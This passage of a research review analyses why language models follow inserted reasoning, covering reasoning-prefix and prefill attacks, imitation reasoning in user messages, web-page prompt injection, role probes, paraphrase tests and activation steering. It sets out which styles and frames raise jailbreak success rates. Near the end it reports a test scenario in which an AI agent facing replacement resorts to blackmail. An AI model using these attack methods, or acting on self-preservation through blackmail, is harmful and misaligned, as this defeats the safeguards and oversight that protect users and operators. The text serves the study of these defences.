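To connect the probe's scores with attack outcomes, Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the CoTness of the inserted passage, which they could measure before the model wrote anything. The success rate rose almost steadily, from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

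But the 626 attempts included the original passages and the reworded ones. The originals had high CoTness and usually worked, while the reworded versions had low CoTness and usually failed. Combining them would make the success rate rise with CoTness even if CoTness did not predict which of the originals would work. In the main experiment, the originals succeeded against this model more than 80% of the time, so 90% in the top group is not much higher than their style alone would predict. If the 61% in the table of features is the right comparison, CoTness adds more.

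Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments on the same model with 16 harmful requests. The results went in the same direction, but CoTness no longer predicted whether an attack succeeded among passages of the same style. About 95% of the difference in activations between original and reworded passages also lay outside the directions that the role probes use. The probe might therefore measure a real symptom but not the cause. However, 16 requests are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Mogford's experiments that changed the activations directly were inconclusive.

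In reply, charlescye argued that passages in a single style don't vary enough in CoTness for the relationship to appear. charlescye also narrowed the paper's claim to say that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed, but that the direction the probe finds only measures role confusion and need not be the cause itself. Pushing activations along that direction could then fail to change behavior without refuting the theory. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers then need some other way to control the supposed cause.

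Ye and colleagues have cleaner evidence from a different kind of attack, in which a web page contains a command and gpt-oss-20b is supposed only to summarise the page. They put the same command in 212 different frames, some claiming that it came from the user, some that it came from a tool, and some making no claim about its source. In 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the command's Userness was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

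They also checked whether Userness mattered beyond what the frame claimed, by fitting this equation:

log [p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84(user) − 0.64(tool)

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. The term "user" is 1 if the frame names the user as the source and 0 otherwise, and likewise for "tool". Among frames that make the same claim, raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, since e^0.601 ≈ 1.8. The Userness coefficient of 6.01 has a standard error of 1.30, so chance is unlikely to explain the association.

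charlescye compares this experiment to the method of instrumental variables, which economists use when they can't control a suspected cause directly. They look for something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome in no other way. In this case, the frame shifts the role that the model assigns to the command, and the command itself stays the same. Any other factor behind the result would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance. According to the reply, a factor that did all of this would be the role itself or part of it.

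The argument assumes that the frames affect the outcome only by changing whose text the model takes the command to be. But a frame that looks like the header of a chat message also separates the command from the rest of the page, and that might make the model more likely to act on it. The argument also depends on what counts as part of a role. The model may have treated the framed command as an instruction without representing who wrote it. Ye and colleagues could fairly say that being an instruction is part of what the user role means, but then the evidence is about the command's authority rather than who the model thinks wrote it. Similarly, a model might treat the conclusion of imitation reasoning as settled without classing the passage as its own, and the experiments so far don't separate the two.

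Gupta and Tembey (2026) also found that role scores are related to attack success in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they trained role probes on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B and gave each model 2,000 prompts with commands hidden in outside text. They measured Systemness and calculated how often an attack would score higher than a harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen, this rate was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for unsuccessful ones. For Gemma, the gap was much smaller, at 0.80 and 0.76. In both models, a score based on where the model directs its attention distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts better than the role score did. These results are correlations, and they concern system text rather than reasoning.

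Style can also dominate a probe's role scores in a model whose behavior doesn't depend on what the probe measures. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) confirmed that role scores predict successful attacks in gpt-oss-20b, and found that changing the activations along the role direction affects the model's behavior. The role direction had no such connection with behavior in Qwen3-30B, even though this is one of the four models in which Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags.

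The choice of layer also matters. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Probes told the two uses apart in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scoring about 0.92 (chance is 0.5) even when the researchers reversed the link between use and quotation marks after training. In separate tests on the Qwen model, changing the activations along the direction that separates the two uses never altered the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but altered 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. The probes could therefore detect the difference at earlier layers than those where changing it had much effect. Ye and colleagues' scores come mostly from middle layers, so they may show that information about roles is present there without showing that the model uses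 it there.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they probed only models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. They tested the attack more widely, but the success rates for closed models can't show which role those models assigned to the text.

In the June 2026 update of their write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist imitation reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust text that doesn't quite sound like their own thinking, but still don't use the tags to identify its source. If so, the models are judging style more strictly, and a better imitation might still succeed. This is an informal observation, however. To test it, researchers would need to copy a model's genuine reasoning word for word into a user's message and check whether the model still trusts it.

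## Does the effect survive rewording?

Rewording is the first change for which the three explanations predict different results. Priming predicts a weaker effect, semantic commitment predicts little change, and role attribution predicts a drop only if the new version no longer sounds like the model. When Ye and colleagues reworded imitation reasoning in user messages, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Studies that reword text in the model's own turn have mostly found much smaller drops.

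### What a paraphrase test has to control

A paraphrase ablation rewords a text while keeping its content, to see whether its effect survives. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) shows that keeping the content is difficult. They had one model reword the unfinished chains of thought of nine reasoning models. GPT-5.1 then compared samples of the originals and paraphrases, and judged that 92% to 98% contained equivalent steps, depending on the subject. But about 15% of the sentences in the models' ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the paraphrases. A judge that looks for matching steps can miss this difference, because a tentative step and a confident one can contain the same calculation. Researchers might then attribute to the wording an effect that came from lost caution.

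*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) uses a stricter check for arithmetic. It breaks each text into its calculations and accepts a rewrite only if it has the same calculations, in the same order, with the same results. This check catches a missing step, but it doesn't notice when a rewrite drops a hedge such as "maybe". It also doesn't work for passages that argue for an action without calculating anything, where researchers would have to compare the conclusion, the reasons, and how strongly each version states them.

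Researchers also need several paraphrasers, because each one replaces the original style with its own. Von Recum and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' activations to tell original reasoning from reworded reasoning, with up to 99.6% accuracy. They suggest that models represent their own style differently from other styles. But Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise Qwen's style.

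It isn't obvious how capable a paraphraser should be. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a weak one may leave out something important, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, might deliberately preserve a hidden signal. Even without intending to preserve anything, a copy would tend to write in the tested model's style, so the effect would survive rewording whether role attribution or semantic commitment caused it.

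The reworded passage should be about as long as the original. A shorter one may give fewer reasons or state the conclusion fewer times, and a longer one puts more text between the start of the passage and the model's reply. Researchers can ask for rewordings of similar length and discard pairs whose lengths differ too much.

The two versions should also be about equally probable to the target model. For a passage of n tokens, the average surprise per token is:

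s = −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If s is 1 for the original and 2 for the paraphrase, the model gave their tokens typical probabilities of about 37% and 14%. The paraphrase could then have less influence just because it is less predictable. To control for this, researchers could write many paraphrases and keep those with about the same s as the original. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe doing this.

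A passage and its paraphrase can have the same average effect while changing the answers to different questions. Suppose each changes the model's answer on 50 out of 100 questions. If both change the same 50, that would suggest wording hardly matters, but if the paraphrase changes the other 50, the outcome on every question depended on wording. Researchers need to compare the two versions question by question, with several attempts at each because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

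Finally, the rewording procedure can affect results even when no words change. In an exploratory test for *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) asked a model to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks so that each block could be reworded. The tags alone lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 7 percentage points. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. A sound test therefore needs a control in which the text goes through every step except the rewording.

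### Everyday choices in two voices

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of rewording text in a model's own turn. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions about everyday choices, then cut these to 1,527, mainly by removing duplicates. They kept eight models that could continue a prefill and had a stable preference on at least 327 questions. Each model had 346 to 673 such questions.

For each question, the tested model wrote passages arguing for its usual choice and for the other option, using all three kinds of inserted text: unfinished reasoning, an unfinished answer, and a complete earlier reply. Four other models then reworded each passage in their own style without seeing the question. The researchers asked them to keep the same arguments and a similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked which option each passage favoured, and the researchers dropped the passages it couldn't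 place correctly. This check didn't measure how strongly each passage argued for its option.

The tested model's version counts as its "own voice" and the other four as a "foreign voice". The researchers measured resistance (moving away from the passage's position) and detection (disowning the text when asked afterwards). The model had to answer the detection question without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of inserted passages that argued against its usual choice in its own voice, depending on the kind of text. It never disowned text it had written. It resisted 48.6% of the passages placed in its reasoning. Across models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Opus often resisted without detecting the insertion, and in 40% of the replies where it resisted, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position.

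The researchers fitted a regression to 19,543 trials with Opus. For resistance, the equation was:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + 3.92D + 0.07V − 0.29DV + m + u

Here p is the probability of resistance. D is 1 if the passage argues against the model's usual choice, and V is 1 if the passage is in a foreign voice. The constant a sets the starting rate, m adjusts it for the kind of inserted text, and u adjusts it for each question. For detection, the coefficients were 0.59 for direction (D), 1.56 for voice (V) and −0.11 for their interaction.

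These coefficients are in log-odds, which are hard to interpret directly, so the table converts them to probabilities. The conversion uses an assumed detection rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, for passages that argue for the usual choice in the model's own voice. A foreign voice multiplies these odds by e^1.56, or about 4.8, which gives odds of 0.25 and a probability of 20%.

| Inserted passage | Detection | Resistance |
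|---|---|---|
| For the usual choice, own voice | 5% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) |
| For the usual choice, foreign voice | 20% | 5% |
| For the other option, own voice | 9% | 73% |
| For the other option, foreign voice | 29% | 68% |

The 5% is only an illustration. Opus's real starting rate for resistance was probably lower, since 73% is well above the 48.6% the researchers measured for passages in its reasoning.

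### Why the small effect of voice matters more

A passage's direction, meaning whether it argues for or against the model's usual choice, has by far the largest effect on resistance. Much of that effect comes from using only questions that the model always answered the same way. The model can resist a passage that argues for the other option by answering as it normally would, but it has to abandon its usual choice to resist a passage that argues for that choice. Even a passage with no influence would therefore produce a large direction effect.

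A follow-up test supports this interpretation. The researchers added questions on which Opus had been less consistent, and found that it resisted much more often on questions where its preference was stable. Detection stayed about the same. So the coefficient of 3.92 mainly reflects how firmly Opus preferred one option beforehand, and is weak evidence about how the passage worked.

The voice coefficient doesn't have this problem, because both versions of a passage argue for the same option. A foreign voice made Opus much more likely to say that the text wasn't its own, but hardly changed how often it followed the text. If Opus followed these passages because it recognised its own voice, it should have followed the foreign versions less.

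The estimate of 0.07 rose to 0.47, large enough to look like a real effect, when the researchers left out the separate starting rate for each question. But both coefficients apply only to passages that argue for the usual choice. For passages that argue for the other option, which are more like an attack, the combined effect of voice is 0.07 − 0.29 = −0.22 in the first analysis and 0.47 − 0.43 = 0.04 in the second. A foreign voice did not make Opus noticeably better at resisting in either analysis.

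This result counts against surface-form priming as the main cause, since the rewording changed vocabulary, sentence patterns and tone. It doesn't rule out priming altogether, because a paraphrase of a passage about tea still has to mention tea, the most relevant word. Semantic commitment fits the result well, because the models kept responding to the same position when it was put in new words.

Two things weaken this result as evidence against role attribution. The foreign passages came from other AI assistants, so they may still have sounded enough like an assistant for Opus to classify them as its own turn. The detection question also came after the reply, and Opus may have classified the passage differently when asked about it than when writing the reply.

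Another experiment suggests that closer imitation works somewhat better, which gives role attribution some support. The researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary replies before it wrote the passages, so that the passages would imitate it more closely. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for unfinished answers, and from 9% to 0% for earlier replies. All three Claude models also resisted less often, though this change was smaller. But the passages were newly written rather than paraphrased, so their arguments may have changed along with their style.

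Resistance also rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, and detection by 24 to 28, when a system message warned Opus that somebody might have inserted text and told it not to let such text steer it. Opus can evidently act on a suspicion that text is foreign, even if it rarely does so without a warning. But the instruction not to be steered could account for part of the increase. With the warning, Opus also moved away from its own genuine earlier replies in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

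### Differences between model families

The next table gives odds ratios for all eight models. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. The two columns on voice apply to passages that argue for the other option. They combine the study's coefficients for voice with those for the interaction between voice and direction. These come from the simpler analysis, which has no separate starting rate for each question.

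| Model | Foreign voice: odds of detection | Foreign voice: odds of resistance | Passage for the other option: odds of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.04 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.39 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.8 | 1.07 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.63 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Too rare to estimate | 0.99 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Too rare to estimate | 0.96 | 17.2 |
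| Qwen3-coder | Too rare to estimate | 0.88 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Too rare to estimate | 0.84 | 7.8 |

Voice strongly affected detection in the three Claude models but not in Gemini 3 Flash, which responded mainly to direction. The other four models almost never said that a passage was foreign, but they may still be able to notice style. When the researchers rewrote the passages in absurd styles, Gemma 3 27B disowned 95.7% of passages in cute internet speech, 33.3% in pirate dialect, and only 1.0% in capital letters with exclamation marks. Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 still disowned fewer than 8% in every style.

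Voice had a small effect on resistance, and the direction varied. Sonnet 4.5 resisted foreign voices somewhat more, as role attribution predicts, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted them less. Gemini 3 Flash's resistance fell by 21 percentage points when GPT-4o-mini reworded the unfinished answers. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's style was more persuasive or easier to continue, but the experiment doesn't show why resistance fell.

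Models may also detect an insertion through its format rather than its voice. Outsiders can't write in a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible block of reasoning at the start of the reply. When they let Opus explain why it thought such a passage was foreign, it mentioned the unusual structure in 97% of cases and the voice in only 25%. For unfinished answers, it mentioned the voice in 77% of cases. This experiment is therefore an imperfect substitute for inserting text into a closed model's real chain of thought.

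Longer conversations gave less consistent results. Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own work from other models' fairly well in records of software tasks, but was near chance in ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim successful software work as their own than failed work. In another test, with 14 models and 2,772 conversations, several models could identify replaced replies when asked. When the researchers just asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented on the replacement.

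### Rewording a model's ordinary reasoning

Researchers have also reworded reasoning that the model wrote itself, usually to check whether the wording carries information that human readers can't see. The basic test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant reworded the first sentence of each chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. It did this without seeing the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. It then received the question with the reworded opening, wrote the rest of the chain and answered.

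Lanham and colleagues reworded only part of each chain because the last steps almost always state the answer, and a model could copy it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) supports this precaution. For two Qwen3 models, the last line of the reasoning alone produced accuracy within 2 points of the full reasoning, and removing that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. When a paraphrase keeps the final answer, the effect may therefore appear to survive rewording even if the model ignores the rest of the reasoning.

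Accuracy with the reworded openings closely matched accuracy with the originals on almost every task. This suggests that exact wording mattered little, but the test was weak on most tasks. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on the other tasks, and lowered it on one. Where the original reasoning barely helps, accuracy would hardly change even if rewording removed the whole benefit.

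Roger tested a more capable reasoning model by training it on paraphrased reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded 10,000 correct mathematical chains of thought from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either the originals or the paraphrases. Both sets excluded pairs that differed in length by more than 25%, which were about a tenth of the total. The two trained models were almost equally accurate on 1,500 attempts at mathematics problems. Training on paraphrases made in separate chunks gave slightly lower accuracy, but those paraphrases were not filtered by length.

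A near-zero difference could mean that the original wording contained no hidden information, or that the information survived the paraphrase. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) raises this objection to the method in general. The discussion below Roger's post gives a rough bound on how much hidden information could have helped. If the paraphrase destroyed at least a fifth of it, its full contribution could be at most about five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points, whereas reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the bound also assumes that the benefit falls in proportion to the information lost.

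Even if that guess is right, the study provides little evidence about inserted text. The model trained on paraphrases wrote its own reasoning in the style it had just learned and never had to continue from text in an unfamiliar style. The results show that a model can reason well using different wording, which is compatible with all three explanations of why it follows an attacker's passage.

Von Recum and colleagues tested conditions closer to an attack, because their models had to continue from the reworded text immediately. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, cut each reasoning chain at five points, and sampled eight continuations after every change. They also tried other changes, such as inserting a false fact, an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph or random characters. The models usually still reached the right answer, but rewording, which was supposed to be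 harmless, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change.

The models also kept the less doubtful style of the paraphrase, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning became 22% to 62% shorter. The researchers conclude that the paraphrases removed cues that normally lead a model to check its work. Structural and lexical priming could explain why the new style persisted, but the models might also have taken the confident tone as a sign that the earlier steps were sound.

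High accuracy in this experiment doesn't show that the reworded text kept its influence. The researchers chose problems that every model could already solve, so a model that ignored the paraphrase and started again would usually count as robust. A reasoning-prefix attack argues for a conclusion that the model would not normally reach, so it fails if the model ignores the passage. The experiments on everyday choices are more relevant because their passages also argue for an answer that the model would not have given.

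### Two results that seem to conflict

Rewording imitation reasoning in a user message nearly eliminated its effect, but rewording a passage in the model's own turn hardly changed how often models followed it. In the user message, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which divides the odds of success by about 14. In the experiments on everyday choices, the largest change in the direction that role attribution predicts was in Sonnet 4.5, where writing the passage in a foreign voice divided the odds of following it by about 1.4.

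The difference in placement is a plausible explanation. In the model's own turn, the role tag and position already mark the text as the model's, and the model has to continue an unfinished sentence whoever wrote it. Style may add little to these cues. In a user message, the tag marks the passage as somebody else's, so style may be the only thing that makes it look like reasoning. Rewording would then remove the one cue the attack depends on. This explanation would also fit the blind spot that Tsui found for mistakes in a model's own turn.

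So far this is only a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the passage | User message | Model's own turn |
| Stakes | Harmful requests | Everyday choices |
| Models | Six OpenAI reasoning models | Eight models from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and DeepSeek |
| Outcome | Whether the reply provides what the harmful request asked for | Whether the final choice moves away from the passage |
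| Change of style | From the target model's reasoning style to ordinary prose | From the model's own voice to another assistant's |
| Paraphrasers | One | Four |
| Check on meaning | Instruction to keep the content | Instruction to keep the arguments, plus a check of which option the passage favours |

The change of style may matter as much as where the text appears. Rewriting clipped reasoning as ordinary prose could make it stop sounding like reasoning, whereas a passage changed from Claude's voice to GPT-4o's still sounds like an AI assistant. If so, role attribution could explain both results.

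Rewording could also matter more when the stakes are high. A slightly weaker passage may no longer overcome refusal training, whereas a passage about drinks or hobbies has nothing comparable to overcome. Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as saying one wants more power. On these questions, Opus's resistance to passages in its reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection fell almost to chance. They varied the direction and kind of inserted text but not the voice, so the results don't show whether rewording matters more when the stakes are high.

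A single experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would put the same passages in a user message and in the model's own turn, for both harmless choices and requests the model normally refuses. They would write each passage in the model's own reasoning style, in another model's, and in ordinary prose. If placement is the cause, ordinary prose should weaken the passage's effect in a user message but not in the model's own turn, whatever the stakes. If stakes are the cause, ordinary prose should weaken the effect in both places, but only for requests the model normally refuses. If the size of the style change is the cause, ordinary prose should weaken the effect in every condition, and another model's reasoning style should not.

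The researchers would have to choose models that inserted reasoning still affects. It had almost no effect on the three models that Brůna and colleagues tested on harmful requests, and a paraphrase can't weaken an effect that is already close to zero.

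## What changing tokens, sentences and internal activations shows

Rewording a passage changes several things at once. Researchers can make narrower changes by adding or removing a single sentence or token, or by altering the model's activations while the text stays the same. If priming explains a passage's effect, the effect should disappear when researchers disable the parts of the network that copy words. If the model commits to the content, disabling the parts that carry meaning should weaken the effect more. If role attribution is responsible, changing the internal signal for whose text it is should be enough to change the effect. Tsui and Russinovich tested this last prediction and got different results in different models.

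### Two ways to copy a word

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of attention head that help language models repeat earlier text. When a model is about to repeat the word "waxwing", which it reads as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head attends to the next token to copy and makes that token more likely. A concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning, and carries that meaning forward. The researchers compare this to the two ways people read, by sounding out letters or by recognising whole words. One patient who could no longer sound out letters after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

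They found the heads with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another run and measuring how the output changes. The first run used a "clean" prompt made of random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the first token of the word. The second run used a "corrupted" prompt in which other random tokens replaced the whole first half, so the model had no earlier "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the clean run, just before the word, and put it in the same position in the corrupted run. They gave each head two scores:

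concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

token copying score = average of [P(r₁ | patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word ("ax"), and r₁ is the first token of a random sequence that takes the word's place. The concept score measures the token two ahead because a head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" at that point, not "ax". A head might also copy several tokens ahead regardless of meaning, so the researchers also checked the second token of random sequences. The largest effects on that token were at least three times smaller.

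They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated documents. The table shows what happened in Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy or capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

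With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied exactly, keeping the content but changing some words and their order. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a short computer program in a more compact form. In another test, the researchers recorded the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, then patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so these heads carry a meaning that doesn't depend on the language.

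Some heads copy both wording and meaning, the separation is weaker for single-token words, and disabling token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B. But the experiments are good evidence that models can copy both wording and meaning, by partly separate routes.

These experiments don't show which route a reasoning prefix uses, and the two routes don't match the priming and commitment accounts exactly. A "concept" in these experiments is a word or a name rather than a claim. Concept heads might therefore make tea-related words more likely even after a passage that argues against tea, which would be lexical priming although it works through meaning.

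To find out which route matters, researchers would first have to locate the token heads and concept heads in a reasoning model that follows the passage about tea, since Feucht and colleagues used base models. They would then disable the token heads, the concept heads, or an equal number of random heads in the same layers, and measure how much the passage still raises the share of replies that choose tea. They would also need to run each altered model without the passage, because disabling heads could itself change how often the model chooses tea. If the passage lost its effect only when the token heads were disabled, its exact wording would be the likely cause.

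If the prefix lost its effect when the concept heads were disabled, the researchers would also need to test the version that concludes in favor of cocoa, to separate the effect of the conclusion from that of repeating the idea of tea. Disabling the concept heads in that test would show whether the conclusion also depends on them. It might not, because Feucht and colleagues found that other heads carry the task, such as which language to translate into, and a decision to comply may be more like a task than a word.

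### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could comply with a harmful request because the inserted passage leads it to represent the request as harmless, or it could comply while still representing the request as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in the activations that controls refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a different direction for harmfulness in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

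The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests tended to cluster together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused. They defined the harmfulness direction as the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

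Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

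This test is less conclusive than it looks because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the refusal direction changed the model's correct answer about a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The direction seems to promote refusal words even when they give the wrong answer, so it could have hidden a change in the model's judgement of the cake. In a LessWrong discussion, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may elicit refusal words without a real decision to decline. That fits the wording view, since part of what researchers measure as refusal may be a tendency to produce certain words.

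Some attacks reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. If a reasoning-prefix attack reduced the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact, it would not be working by convincing the model that the request is harmless. But the model could still have adopted the conclusion that it should comply despite the harm, which would also be semantic commitment. Priming or role attribution could also explain the attack.

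To see how a prefill affects the harmfulness signal, researchers would have to measure the signal after the inserted passage. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the user's request, so it can't change the signal at the end of the request, however persuasive it is. An unchanged signal there wouldn't be evidence about the prefill's effect.

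In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals during replies in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, although none of the three kinds of attack they tested was a reasoning prefix. Before the reply began, one kind suppressed the refusal signal, another suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the third suppressed both. Once the model was writing harmful text, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the first two kinds and moderately for the third. They conclude that the model recognises the harm too late to change course.

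The evidence for recognition is fairly weak. The researchers found the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may reflect only the text's topic. They also reported the signal for each attack at the token where it peaked. In two of the three cases, a refusal signal also returned but the model still complied, so a detectable signal may not control what the model writes next.

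Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that the two signals would appear together. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. The same fine-tuning also taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests, which could account for some of the drop, so the result is not strong causal evidence that separating the signals makes attacks possible.

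### Editing a description of an activation

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) changed activations by editing text that describes them. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. Vitenko trained a pair for Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at the ends of paragraphs in the model's chains of thought on mathematics problems.

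The last part of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one in which the model doubts its work (the doubt edit) or carries on with the solution (the continue edit). The second model rebuilt an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one. Vitenko took the difference d between them and added it to the real activation h:

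h′ = h + 0.25 ‖h‖ (d / ‖d‖)

The added vector was only a quarter as long as the activation, because larger changes suppressed doubt even in the control conditions and so would not have shown whether the meaning of the edit mattered. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt, at 200 points where the model had originally carried on and 200 where it had written "Wait".

| Point in the reasoning | Nothing added | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector of the same length |
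|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

The doubt edit made doubt about four times as common at ordinary points, but the random vector had no such effect. The preceding text was the same in every condition, so the change in activations caused the difference. This is evidence that a model's readiness to reconsider is part of its internal state, and an inserted passage might change that state too.

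But the experiment doesn't separate words from meaning. The doubt edit's text included "Wait", and Vitenko counted a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contained "Wait" or another marker from a fixed list. An edit that only made those words more likely would have produced the same result. The wording of the edits also mattered. Five paraphrases of the continue edit produced directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees.

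The doubt edit also stopped working when Vitenko averaged it over 35 points in one chain and added the average throughout the model's reasoning. Doubtful paragraphs did not clearly increase at any of three strengths. The averaged continue edit did work, and adding its exact opposite nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs at the lowest strength. The averaged doubt edits all came from points just before the model expressed doubt anyway, so they may have had little to add.

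### Sentences that fit and sentences that don't

Inserting a sentence is less precise than changing one activation, but it is closer to what an attacker does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into chains of thought in two test scenarios. In one, an AI agent reads company emails, learns that it will be replaced, and may resort to blackmail. In the other, the agent may report somebody's misconduct. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or otherwise gave the model a reason to stop.

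Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning the researchers wrote them by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's reasoning in another context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the reporting.

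The immediate effects were more similar. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 67.4% of the on-policy sentences and after 62.0% to 64.7% of the off-policy ones. The off-policy sentences often influenced the next few words, but the model usually returned to its earlier plan.

The same sentence in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote it, so the on-policy sentences must have differed from the off-policy ones in some way. They probably fitted the situation better, since many of the off-policy sentences were generic or out of place. Those sentences were a poor match in both content and style, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

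The sentences from the same model are the most informative about role attribution. They were in the model's own style and in its own chain of thought, yet they had about as little effect as handwritten ones. If models followed inserted reasoning mainly because of its style, these sentences should have had a larger effect. But a single short sentence may not contain much style, and these sentences opposed a plan the model had already begun. A reasoning-prefix attack usually inserts a longer passage before the model has made a plan, so it could have a much larger effect.

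Macar and colleagues also removed sentences. Models often restated a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped returning, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. The same method could test whether a model is committed to an inserted conclusion. If the model still chooses tea after researchers delete the sentence where it made that choice, the choice doesn't depend on that sentence. But while the inserted passage remains in the context, the model could be taking the conclusion from that passage again.

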